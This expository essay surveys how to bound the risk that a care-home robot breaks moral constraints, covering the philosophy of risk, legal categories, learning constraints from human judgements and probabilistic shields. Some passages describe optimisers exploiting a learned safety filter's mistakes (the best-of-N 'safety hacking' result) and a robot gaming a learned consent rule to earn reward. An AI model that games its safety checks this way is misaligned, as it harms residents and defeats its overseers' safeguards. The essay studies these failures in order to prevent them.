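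The care home involves far more than two acts. With p = 0.01 per delivery, 1,000 independent deliveries can bring ten expected intrusions and a 99.996% chance of at least one. Keeping the chance of any intrusion below 1% over 1,000 deliveries requires a p of about 0.00001, which is far below what the robot can achieve. Even if it always goes cautiously, its risk is just under 0.002 per delivery, so the chance of an intrusion reaches about 1% after five deliveries and 86% after 1,000.

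### Attempts to rescue the threshold

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend thresholds for constraints and base them on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to their own 4% risk, and no individual can object to the combined 7.84%, so the agent may shoot both. They also point out that any system of criminal courts will convict some innocent people over time, yet hardly anyone concludes that courts are forbidden.

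For the care home, this suggests a bound per resident. But the robot visits the same residents repeatedly, and risks to one person can add up. Lee-Stronach gives the example of a patient with three conditions, each needing a drug that may cause harm. The risk from each drug is below the threshold, but the combined risk is above it, even though only one person is involved. A resident who receives 20 deliveries a year, each with p = 0.01, has an 18% chance of at least one intrusion and can object to that on their own behalf. A per-person bound therefore still needs to specify the period over which risk is added up.

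A bound on each person's risk also permits too much when the risk is spread thinly. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) imagines someone who wants to drive to a shop for running shoes and learns that driving will release a virus. The virus will spread around the world until it reaches the one person who isn't immune, and kill them. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, which is below any sensible threshold, but somebody will almost certainly die. The trip is surely wrong, so a per-person bound can't be the only one.

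Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves a general version of the problem for any rule that judges a risky act by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it with the alternatives. If such a rule reaches a verdict on every act, permits some risks and forbids others, it will sometimes give different verdicts on the same conduct, depending on whether we describe it as one act or as a series. We could avoid this by always judging conduct at a single level of description, such as the delivery or the year, but Lee-Stronach warns that this is ad hoc without a reason for choosing that level.

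A fixed threshold also fails to distinguish between options that all exceed it. Patrick Hawley proposed in 2008 that an agent should exclude every option above the threshold and choose among the rest. Lee-Stronach answers with a doctor who has thirty patients, each with a 90% chance of responding to drug A, which harms those who don't respond. Giving it to all thirty has a 96% chance of harming someone. If the threshold is 95%, Hawley's rule excludes this option, along with every use of drug B, which is worse for each patient. No options remain, although drug A is plainly the best choice. A designer who sets an unattainable bound for a robot has the same problem, and should at least add an instruction to minimise the risk.

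Making that instruction the whole rule avoids the inconsistency. The agent first minimises wrongdoing and uses other benefits only to break ties, much as Neufeld's agent ranks norms above reward. But a robot that may stay in its dock would then never deliver anything, unless withholding medicine also counts as a wrong. Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes, for example those with odds below 1 to 99 relative to the most likely one. The robot would then ignore the risk of an intrusion on the cautious route, where the odds relative to a delivery are 1 to 500, but not on the direct route, where they are about 1 to 32. This is sensible for one delivery, but over 1,000 deliveries on the cautious route the robot would be ignoring an 86% chance of at least one intrusion.

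Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use ordinary expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach's thesis illustrates this by capping the value of lesser goods. Saving a life is worth 10, and the value of curing headaches rises with the number cured but always stays below 10. No number of cured headaches therefore outweighs saving a life for certain. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so a sure cure for thousands of headaches, worth about 5, outweighs it.

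Whether this answers Jackson and Smith depends on how often the count towards the ceiling restarts. Suppose an intrusion has a disvalue of 10, the first quick delivery adds 0.3 in convenience, and the total value of convenience stays below 10. The direct route adds 0.028 to the risk of intrusion, an expected disvalue of 0.28, so a robot that restarts the count each night should take it. Over 1,000 deliveries, the direct route causes 28 extra intrusions on average, with a disvalue of 280, for convenience worth less than 10. The series is therefore impermissible, even though each delivery is permissible when judged alone. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that the approach needs a principled account of when to judge acts together, and suggests doing so when they settle claims that compete over time.

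Tenenbaum accepts the conclusion that the others try to avoid. He argues that prohibitions apply to kinds of intentional act. Risk matters because it affects which kind of act a person performs, such as endangering someone rather than imposing a trivial risk. A policy is also a different act from the acts that make it up. Suppose you take your dog to work, where an unidentified colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if the two of you were stuck in a lift with the dog. Taking the dog in the lift occasionally is fine. But if you become the lift operator and ride up and down all day, bringing the dog every day is wrong, even though no single ride is riskier than before.

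This seems the best of the replies for a robot. People can drift into a series of acts without deciding on it, but whoever installs the robot chooses a policy for all its deliveries at once and knows roughly how many there will be. The moral limit therefore applies to the whole deployment, and a limit per delivery is only a way to meet it. But Tenenbaum gives no numbers and thinks the boundary between trivial risk and endangerment is vague. A model checker requires an exact number, and any exact number will permit one policy and forbid another that is practically the same.

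### Choosing what the limit applies to

Suppose a company runs 100 robots for ten years. Each makes 1,000 deliveries a year in a home with 50 residents, so every resident gets 20. Each delivery puts one resident's privacy at risk and takes up to ten attempts. A limit of 1% then allows very different amounts of harm, depending on what it applies to:

| The 1% limit applies to | Largest risk per delivery | Expected intrusions in the fleet's million deliveries |
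|---|---|---|
| Each attempt | 0.096 | 96,000 |
| Each delivery | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Each resident, per year | 0.0005 | 500 |
| Each home, per year | 0.00001 | 10 |
| The whole fleet, over ten years | 0.00000001 | 0.01 |

The cautious robot meets only the limits per attempt and per delivery. The table assumes that intrusions are independent. If they aren't, dividing the total limit by the number of deliveries still gives a safe limit for each delivery, because the total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks.

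A limit on the risk of each action is easy to enforce, since software can check actions one at a time, but the total risk it permits depends on how finely the designer divides the task. Tenenbaum points out that if you may not shoot at Mary with four bullets in a six-chamber revolver, you also may not shoot at her with six such revolvers holding one bullet each. The chance of firing at least one bullet is 66.7% in the first case and 66.5% in the second. If the designer halves the robot's time step, the robot takes twice as many actions, and a small limit per action permits nearly twice the total risk.

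A limit per resident suits rights such as privacy, because it addresses what each person could reasonably refuse to accept. A limit for the whole fleet addresses whether anyone should deploy the robots at all, which is the question in the virus case. But if the fleet limit caps the chance of *any* intrusion, the permitted risk per delivery falls tenfold when the fleet grows tenfold, even though the benefits have grown too. The company could avoid this stricter limit by splitting into ten smaller companies.

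Such a limit also doesn't depend on how many intrusions occur. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of a software fault that makes it intrude on all 1,000 of its deliveries in a year. It meets the 1% limit per home. A robot with an independent 1% risk on each delivery exceeds that limit by a wide margin, although the expected number of intrusions is ten for both. It would make more sense to combine a limit per resident with a limit on the expected number of intrusions across the fleet, since the second limit treats these two robots alike.

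### What a single number leaves out

An average can be low because a few people bear all the risk. If the ten expected intrusions in a home fall on two residents whose doors don't close, each has a 25% risk per delivery and a 99.7% chance of an intrusion during the year, while the other 48 face no risk. Lee-Stronach argues that fairness often requires considering the risks to particular people, while the overall probability may be enough for a risk that everyone shares, such as a nuclear disaster. A shield that randomises between routes can spread the risk across more people, though this doesn't by itself lower the total.

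Violations also differ in severity. The label *intrude* covers both rolling a few centimetres past a door and entering while someone is undressing. Tenenbaum imagines an owner who charges children to pet a llama that doesn't spit. The owner can let a girl pet it if being spat on would merely upset her. If the owner learns that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life, it becomes wrong to let her near, although the llama is no more likely to spit. Tenenbaum's explanation is that the owner may no longer *know* that the llama won't spit, because the stakes are higher. A simpler explanation is that the acceptable probability of a harm falls as its severity rises. On either explanation, the designer needs separate labels and bounds for minor and serious violations.

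A low probability of violating a constraint doesn't excuse failing to check, either. Tenenbaum's example is a host who must not serve meat to a vegetarian. Learning that the guest has always lived in Texas makes it likely that she eats meat, but the host still has to ask. Similarly, if 99.5% of bedrooms are empty at noon, a robot that enters without knocking meets a 0.01 bound on the probability of walking in on someone, even though it could have checked by knocking.

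Finally, it matters whether anyone foresaw the violation. If the occasional passenger's dog makes a colleague ill, the owner can call it a tragic coincidence, but the lift operator can't, because someone was likely to fall ill sooner or later. A care home that plans 1,000 deliveries with a proven bound of 0.01 on each is in the same position, since it knows that about ten intrusions may follow.

### Limits in engineering and law

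Makarova and Abbas admit that a probability threshold can look arbitrary, but they answer that engineers often derive it from component failure rates and an assurance case, a broader argument about what is acceptable in a particular use. Failure rates show what a system can achieve. If the robot relies on a sensor that mistakes an occupied room for an empty one once in 10,000 deliveries, its risk can't be much lower than that.

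The acceptable level of risk has to come from outside the guarantee. If the company decides to tolerate ten expected intrusions in a million deliveries, the sensor, the consent records, the brakes and the choice of route can together contribute at most 0.00001 expected intrusions per delivery. The sensor alone contributes ten times that, so the company must improve the sensor or defend a higher limit, perhaps by arguing that machines need only match human conduct.

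Legal rules restrict more than outcomes. Ashton (2020), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts them into six types, to which the table adds care-home versions:

| Type of law | Example from Ashton | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted state | Driving too fast in a town | Being in the bedroom |
| Caused state | Contributing to disorder in a financial market | Getting into the bedroom by its own action |
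| Restricted conduct | Careless driving | Racing past open doors |
| Conduct that causes a state | Causing death by careless driving | Injuring a resident by racing past |
| Inchoate offence | Attempted murder | Trying a locked door |
| Offence of intent | Placing market orders in order to cancel them | Entering in order to watch |

Safe reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with the simplest type of law, restricted states. Ashton notes that the law generally prohibits causing death, not death itself. Similarly, if someone pushes the robot into a forbidden bedroom, the robot is in a restricted state but didn't cause this. To follow the other types of law, an agent often needs a memory of its past actions, a model that predicts their effects and a way to tell what it caused. Ashton knew of no temporal logic that could express intent.

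None of these example laws specifies a value of p. Probability enters through foreseeability, which helps distinguish degrees of fault. With direct intent, a person wants the outcome. With oblique intent, the outcome is a side effect of what they do, and with recklessness or negligence, it was foreseeable to some degree. Some legal tests concern what the accused actually foresaw, which makes them hard to apply to an agent that learns which actions earn reward without predicting their effects. Others concern what an outside observer would have foreseen. Ashton points out that these require the agent's model to be accurate, so a conveniently wrong model couldn't justify an illegal policy.

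A violation bound most resembles the law of inchoate offences, because conduct can breach it without causing harm. The always-direct robot breaks a bound of 0.01 even on nights when it delivers without incident. A robot that meets the bound may still intrude, and the home may be held responsible. The home could then use the proof as evidence that it took care, but the resident could use it as evidence that the home foresaw the intrusion.

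Ashton, a computer scientist, offers the classification only as a starting point, since courts keep changing what causation and intent mean. But the law at least gives a designer written rules to consult and courts to settle disputes about them. Ethics has no such single source, so a designer who wants a robot to follow a moral rule may have to learn the rule from people's judgements.

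## Learning the constraint from human judgements

To apply the rule "enter only with consent", a robot has to recognise consent. A resident may nod, call "come in", leave the door open every morning, or say yes while half asleep. Staff can usually tell which of these count as consent, but few could write down how they tell. The designer can instead collect cases, ask people to label entry in each as acceptable or unacceptable, and train a program to label new cases. The labelling function is then also an estimate, and its errors add to any in the dynamics model.

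### Can anyone prove that learned morality is right?

In 2016, the computer scientist Francesca Rossi asked whether people could embed morality in a statistical learning system and prove that nothing morally wrong would happen. In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018) answer that something weaker can be proved.

A proof that an act is moral has to specify an ethical theory, because theories such as Kant's ethics and Mill's utilitarianism conflict in many situations. The theories agree less often as the range of situations widens, so Shaw and colleagues conclude that the setting must be narrow too. A rule about bedroom doors in one care home might be narrow enough, but a general rule to "treat people well" is not.

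They also lower the target, requiring only that a machine do at least as well as people, because nobody demands proof that a person will never do wrong. This replaces "never" with an error rate, which learning theory can bound. They go on to excuse a machine's conduct while it is still learning its society's values, and ask only that a population of machines largely keep the rules. This seems too lenient for robots, because a carer who keeps walking in on people does so in one home, while a robot's mistake recurs in every home that runs the same software. Using people as the standard would also require measuring how often human carers intrude.

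Shaw and colleagues describe moral learning as finding a function from situations to actions, given examples of good choices. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible function. For example, if a robot has labels for every case but one, exactly half of the rules that fit those labels classify the last case as acceptable. The robot can then only guess, unless the designer excludes most rules in advance.

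### How many examples are enough

Suppose the true rule belongs to a finite set H of candidate rules. (In this section, H means that set, not the horizon.) The learner sees N independent random cases with their correct labels and picks any candidate that fits them all.

Call a candidate bad if it mislabels more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad candidate fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and fits all N with probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εN). This is no more than δ if

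N ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Shaw and colleagues misleadingly call this a lower bound on the required number of samples. That many samples are *sufficient* when the true rule is in the set, but fewer are often enough.

Suppose each case has 20 yes/no features, such as whether the door is open, and the designer wants ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If the rule is a simple conjunction, such as "consent and daytime", each feature must be true, must be false or doesn't matter, so there are 3^20 candidate rules, or about 3.5 billion, and about 2,500 examples are enough. If any rule is possible, there are 2^1,048,576 candidates, and the formula gives about 73 million examples.

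That is more than the 1,048,576 possible cases, so labelling every case once would be easier. The formula is also very loose here, since about 4.8 million random draws would cover 99% of the cases if all were equally likely. But any method would still have to label nearly every case, because without a restriction on the rules, a label for one case gives no information about any other.

Since ε is an error rate per case, a delivery that involves ten decisions needs ε = 0.001, and about 25,000 examples, to keep the chance of any mistake within 1%.

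If no candidate is exactly right, the learner can only look for the best one. The standard number of examples sufficient for this is (2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ), or about 513,000 for the conjunctions. Even then, the guarantee is only that the learned rule's error is at most 0.01 above that of the best candidate, which may be a poor rule.

Shaw and colleagues concede that finding a suitable set of rules and enough examples may be harder than writing the norms by hand.

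### Agreement among machines

Their fallback is a network of agents that learn from one another. Each agent i has a moral view x_i and moves it towards the views of the agents it communicates with:

dx_i/dt = −Σ_j α_ij × (x_i − x_j),

where α_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. If the agents communicate often enough, their views provably converge.

The theorem holds whether or not the shared view is right. Suppose four robots have learned to knock and enter at once, while a fifth waits 60 seconds for an answer. With equal weights, all five settle on waiting 12 seconds. If residents need a minute to answer, only the fifth robot was right, and the network has made it enter too soon.

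Shaw and colleagues also let the weights depend on trust, so that societies with different morals can form separate clusters. An agent trusts another more when the other's actions look moral by the first agent's current principles. This makes the problem worse in the example, because the four hasty robots learn to trust one another and ignore the fifth.

Shaw and colleagues expect the learned rules to stay within the range of human morality, because the machines start from human examples and the network may include people. That would keep the robots' behavior close to that of the people around them, but if the staff enter rooms without asking, the robots will learn to do so too. A proposed check for contradictions among the learned rules would also miss a rule like "enter whenever you like", because it contradicts none of the others. They had not built the checker or the network, and listed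 both as next steps.

### When the agent chooses the cases

The sample bound applies to new cases that arise in the same way as the training cases, but a robot that optimises its behaviour changes which cases arise. Suppose the examples come from the staff's rounds, and the learned rule mistakes any voice in the room for an invitation. On those rounds, the resident is asleep with the television on in 0.5% of cases, so the rule meets ε = 0.01. But the robot is rewarded more for quick deliveries and learns that it gets in fastest during the evening programmes. If 30% of residents are asleep in front of the television at that time, the robot intrudes on 30% of its visits, even though the bound still holds for the staff's rounds.

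This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward at first improves performance on the true objective and later makes it worse.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, calculate how quickly optimisation can find a learned filter's mistakes. In their setting, a language model drafts N answers, a filter discards those it labels unsafe, and a learned reward picks the best of the rest. Suppose the filter wrongly passes a fraction ε of the drafts and the reward prefers exactly those. The chance of picking an unsafe answer is then 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is at least 1 − δ once

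N ≥ (1/ε) × ln(1/δ).

A learner and an optimiser need the same number of random cases to find a rule's errors. The PAC bound for a single candidate rule puts this number at 300 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, while 2,500 examples were needed to guarantee that error rate for the conjunctions. A robot that compares a few hundred plans before each delivery will therefore probably find a mistake in its rule, if its plans resemble the training cases, and it will exploit the mistake if doing so increases its reward.

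Whether choosing from more drafts increases the share of unsafe answers depends on the reward. Wachi and colleagues tested the filter on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a second classifier to judge which answers were unsafe. With one reward model, the share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, and the same drafts and filter, it fell to 6.8%. In the care home, the reward favours breaking the constraint, because entering without waiting is quicker.

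One remedy is to limit how far the optimiser may depart from the original distribution. Let κ be the unsafe share of the options that pass the filter, and P the unsafe share after optimisation. Wachi and colleagues prove that

|P − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)),

where C is how many times likelier the optimiser makes the options it picks, on average. With κ = 0.01 and C = 2, P can still be as high as 11%. Keeping it below 2% requires C to be about 1.01, which leaves little room to optimise. Even with C = 1, the original 1% remains.

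Another remedy is to update the learned function as the agent's behaviour changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains a language model's reward function, giving more weight to the old examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't supply a case with a sleeping resident and a television if the staff never labelled one.

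### Asking about disputed cases

A safer approach is to collect labels where the agent's policy would take it, and to keep it away from doubtful cases until those are labelled. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) does this with the SABRE algorithm, which keeps every candidate rule that fits the labels so far. The agent may take an action only if all of these rules classify it as safe. If the rules disagree, the agent doesn't take the action, and a person labels the case between episodes. For part of its training, the agent is rewarded for reaching such cases instead of for doing its task, so that it finds them quickly.

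A robot can learn a rule from few labels if the rule is a conjunction of conditions. Suppose it knows one acceptable case, with consent, an open door and daylight. It then asks about the same case with the door closed. If that is also acceptable, the door doesn't matter, and if not, the rule requires an open door. One such question per feature is enough to learn the whole rule, so with 20 binary features, 21 labels, including the one for the first case, determine the answer for all 1,048,576 cases. SABRE can't always learn this quickly, because it can ask only about states it has observed, and it has to reach them safely.

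If the true rule is among the candidates, the agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards, whatever the distribution of cases. This leaves no wrongly permitted actions for an optimiser to exploit. The δ in the theorem applies only to whether the final policy's reward is close to that of the best safe policy. In a small test with five-step episodes, SABRE queried labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met and took no unsafe actions. An ordinary learner took many unsafe actions and ended with about the same reward.

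The guarantee also requires correct labels and a policy already known to be safe, such as standing still. One wrong label can be disastrous. If a tired carer mistakenly says that entering without consent is fine in the test case, the robot drops consent from the rule and treats every entry without consent as proven safe. Bennett and colleagues call the assumption that the candidates include the true rule a major limitation.

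In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor as it acts, when a mistake may be irreparable. They prove that in general, the agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that is learnable in a standard sense, the agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. Like the sample bound, this result depends on restricting the possible rules in advance. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks whenever its state is too far from those for which it has relevant answers.

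### Learning from what people do

People can also teach a rule by following it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses records of experts' behaviour to infer the constraints they obey (surveyed in Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). For example, if a nurse always walks around the lounge even though cutting through it would be quicker, the shortcut is probably forbidden.

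*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a PAC guarantee for this kind of inference. Many constraints can explain the same behaviour, so the paper's algorithms estimate the whole set of minimal explanations. With confidence 1 − δ, each constraint in the true set has a match in the estimated set whose predicted costs are within ε of its own, and vice versa. The sufficient number of samples grows in proportion to S × A/ε², and is larger when some alternatives earn almost the same reward as the expert's choices.

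The method can't detect a constraint that never changed what the expert did. For this reason, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones in two of the four grid worlds that Yue and colleagues tested. Suppose the garden path past the bedroom windows is longer, so nurses never use it. The robot learns no rule against it. If the home later moves the charging dock to the garden, the path becomes the shortest route, and the robot takes it.

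*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) avoids this by keeping the robot close to what people have demonstrated. When the constraint is a limit on expected cost, choosing at random between two safe policies is also safe, since its expected cost lies between theirs. The method therefore allows only policies that behave, on average, like some mixture of the demonstrations. These policies are provably safe even when the experts' goals are unknown, but the method may exclude many other safe policies.

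A learned constraint also depends on how the demonstrator can move. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, methods that infer constraints from demonstrations recover every state from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid a violation, not just the violations themselves. If bedrooms are off limits, demonstrations from a heavy robot that needs a metre to stop would make the floor outside each bedroom seem forbidden too, and a lighter robot that learned from them would be needlessly cautious. Demonstrations from people, who can stop at once, reveal roughly the forbidden area itself, and a planner can then add the robot's own stopping distance.

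Most of these methods assume that experts do the best they can within the rules. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use this assumption to learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. Their method generates variations of the expert's behavior that would have earned more reward, and treats them as probable violations. A robot learning from a nurse who avoids the stairs because of a bad knee would therefore learn that stairs are forbidden. Zhang and colleagues also note that inverse constrained reinforcement learning has few theoretical guarantees of how accurately it recovers constraints.

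### When the judges disagree

All these guarantees assume one true rule to learn. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, doubt that moral data can usually satisfy this assumption, because judgements vary with the person, the time and the context. If a randomly chosen judge disagrees with the majority 10% of the time, no rule can match such judges more than 90% of the time, however many examples the learner has.

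The designer could define the majority's answer as correct. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral question, because someone still has to decide who gets a vote, how to ask them and how to combine their answers. For bedroom privacy, a majority vote of residents seems wrong from the start, since nine people who don't mind visits can't consent for the tenth.

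Majority voting can also invalidate a safety proof, because the majority's rule may not have the form the proof assumes. Suppose one judge permits entry whenever the resident consents, another whenever the door is open, and a third whenever it is daytime. Each judge's rule is a simple conjunction, but the majority's rule, "at least two of the three", is not. A robot that assumes a conjunction starts from a case with all three features and asks about removing each one separately. Two judges still approve each time, so the robot concludes that none of the features matters. It then treats entering through a closed door at night without consent as proven safe, although all three judges would forbid it.

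The robot can avoid this error by learning each judge's rule separately and then combining the verdicts, but the designer must choose how to combine them. Under majority rule, two of three judges can waive a protection that the third insists on. Requiring unanimity gives every judge a veto. If ten judges each object to 5% of harmless entries, independently of one another, this rule blocks about 40% of those entries.

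## Computing the permitted actions when the dynamics are known

Suppose the care home has chosen a rule and a limit, and has the full table of transition probabilities. Before the robot makes its first trip, the designer can calculate which actions satisfy the constraint, so the guarantee needs no δ. A shield restricts the agent to those actions. It works even if the agent is untrained, because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

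### The lowest achievable risk

The calculation starts with a number for each state, β(s), which is the probability of a violation if the robot acts as safely as possible from then on. It equals 1 in states that are violations. In all other states,

β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × β(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, and β(s) is the risk of the safest action.

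Value iteration solves this equation by repeated substitution. It begins with β = 0 everywhere except in the violations, puts these values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. For the care-home corridor, this gives 0, 0.001, 0.0015, 0.00175 and so on, approaching the cautious robot's 0.001/0.501, or just under 0.002.

Every number in this sequence is too low, because n rounds count only the intrusions in the first n attempts. A designer who stopped after two rounds would think the robot could meet a limit of 0.0015, which no policy can. A safety guarantee therefore needs an upper bound. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gets one from interval iteration, which runs a second calculation from above, starting with β = 1 everywhere. In the corridor, this gives 1, 0.03, 0.016, 0.009, 0.0055 and so on.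 The algorithm stops when the two sequences are close enough and keeps the upper one.

The upper sequence can get stuck if the robot can avoid violations forever by doing nothing. If the robot could wait in the corridor, its lowest risk would be zero, but the sequence would stop falling at 0.002 because waiting leaves the value unchanged. The designer has to find such loops first and set their risk to zero.

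An older kind of shield uses no probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes. The algorithm works backwards from the violations. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can move it to a violation or to another dangerous state. The agent may then take any action that cannot lead to a marked state. In the care home, both routes can end in an intrusion, so the corridor is dangerous and the method permits neither route.

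### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

Krasowski and colleagues sort methods by how they handle actions that fail the check. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose any action and swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, which may come from a random draw or a backup controller. Projection swaps it for the nearest safe action. If the robot proposes to pass a door at 0.8 metres per second and the highest safe speed is 0.5, projection sets the speed to 0.5. No such distance exists between two routes, so a designer would have to use masking or replacement when the robot chooses a route.

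Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. All three methods kept every run safe, whereas the unprotected learners still broke the constraint after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average. Agents using replacement or projection did better and needed fewer interventions when they received a penalty each time the check intervened. This fits Neufeld's Pac-Man results, in which supervision worked well only for agents that had also trained with the norm.

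It is less clear which action the agent should learn from after the shield replaces its choice. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the shield's action, because that action produced it. But in the drone experiments, agents with replacement performed worse under this rule than when the reward was credited to the action they had proposed.

### Why a limit on each step is not enough

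The probabilistic shields that Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2020 evaluate each action separately, by the lowest risk still achievable after it. Könighofer and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with a four-step task in which the total risk of a violation must not exceed 0.1. At each step, action A is safe and action B causes a violation with probability 0.1. The shield permits B at the first step because an agent that then always chooses A stays within the limit. At the second step, it repeats the calculation without counting the risk already taken, and permits B again. An agent that chooses B every time has a 34% chance of a violation.

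Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because shields that keep count tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. But the excess can be large. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a shield of this type on a simulated power-management task with a limit of 1%. A reward-seeking agent violated the constraint with probability 47.9%, the same as without a shield. A care home therefore could not rely on such a shield to keep a promise to its residents of a 1% limit.

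A shield that keeps count cannot always avoid interfering with a robot that was already within the limit. Suppose each delivery is equally likely to be in the left or the right wing, and the robot may intrude in at most 2% of deliveries. A robot that takes the direct route in one wing and the cautious route in the other intrudes in 1.6% of deliveries, while one that takes the direct route in both intrudes in 3%. If the shield blocks the direct route in the left wing, it interferes with a robot that would have been cautious in the right wing and so was safe. If the shield permits the direct route in the left wing, it has to block it in the right wing, and then it interferes with a robot that is direct only there.

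Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that both makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. The shield's input is what the agent does in the current episode, but the violation probability also depends on what the agent would have done in other episodes.

They offer several compromises. An "optimistic" shield is built on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible outside what the shield can observe, so in the example it permits the direct route in both wings and exceeds the limit. A "pessimistic" shield is built on the worst-case assumption and blocks the direct route in both. A third type starts with only the safest actions and adds the agent's own choices one by one, each time checking that the riskiest policy it permits is still within the limit. In the care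 home, this shield permanently permits the direct route only in the wing where the robot first chooses it. Residents there then face a 3% risk per delivery, fifteen times the risk in the other wing, just because the robot happened to choose the direct route in their wing first.

This third type can add new choices while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. If it added them during an episode, it would permit the direct route on the left in episodes that go left and on the right in episodes that go right, and the overall risk would be 3% again.

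The experiments covered models with up to 87,000 states. In the largest, a drone delivery task, a shield that allowed no risk accepted 16% of a reward-seeking agent's choices. The shield built from the agent's own choices accepted 74% when the risk limit was 20%, and it kept the risk at that limit. When the limit was 1%, it accepted only 16%. Moral limits will usually be nearer to 1% than to 20%, so under them such a shield may be little more permissive than one that allows no risk.

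### A budget for the remaining risk

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the problem of the two wings by requiring more from the agent than an action. Their method adds a number q to the state, which is the largest probability of a violation that the robot may still incur. At the start, q equals p. At each step, the agent chooses a probability x(a) for each action a, and also a budget α(s′) for each state it might reach next. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

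- α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state, so that the robot can keep to its new budget.
- Σ x(a) × Σ P(s, a, s′) × α(s′) ≤ q, so that the new budgets average no more than the current one.

With two wings and a limit of 2%, the robot has to divide its budget before it knows which wing it is going to. It might allot 3% to the left wing and 1% to the right. Because the robot has committed to a figure for each wing, the shield can permit the direct route on the left without taking the right into account. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, since it concerns shields that observe only which actions the agent chooses along the way.

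The budget also corrects the error in Makarova and Abbas's test. In the lift example, the lift carries a 4% risk and the overall limit is 5%. A robot that reaches the corridor now has a budget of 0.01/0.96, or 1.04%, so it can't simply take the direct route.

In the original care home, with p = 0.01, let x be the probability of going direct at the first attempt and α the budget for a return to the corridor. The second condition becomes

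0.03x + (1 − x) × (0.001 + 0.499α) ≤ 0.01.

If the robot will always be cautious after that, α is just under 0.002 and x can be up to 28.6%, the same share as under the limit on expected cost. The robot can also save its budget for later. If it is cautious at the first attempt and returns to the corridor, its budget can rise to 1.8%. After a second cautious attempt, the budget can reach 3.4%, which is enough to go direct with certainty. The budget can grow because about half of cautious attempts end in a delivery, after which no risk remains.

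The table compares some policies, using the earlier rewards of ten points for a delivery and minus one for each attempt.

| Policy | Intrusions | Average score | Deliveries on which the robot goes direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct (blocked) | 3% | 8.70 | 100% |
| Direct with probability 28.6% at first, then cautious | 1% | 8.19 | 28.6% |
| Cautious twice, then direct | 0.9% | 8.16 | 24.9% |
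| Always cautious | 0.2% | 7.98 | 0% |

A loose upper bound on β reduces reward but not safety. If the designer stopped the calculation at 0.009 instead of 0.002, the robot could go direct with a probability of at most 18% on its first attempt.

### What the theorems and experiments establish

The safety theorem guarantees that any policy that chooses according to the current state and budget has a probability of at most p of ever reaching a violation. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. A robot that isn't already in violation has no risk within zero steps, which is within the budget. Suppose that the risk within n steps is never more than the budget, whatever the state. The risk within n + 1 steps is then at most the average of the next budgets, which the second condition keeps at or below the current budget, q. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps.

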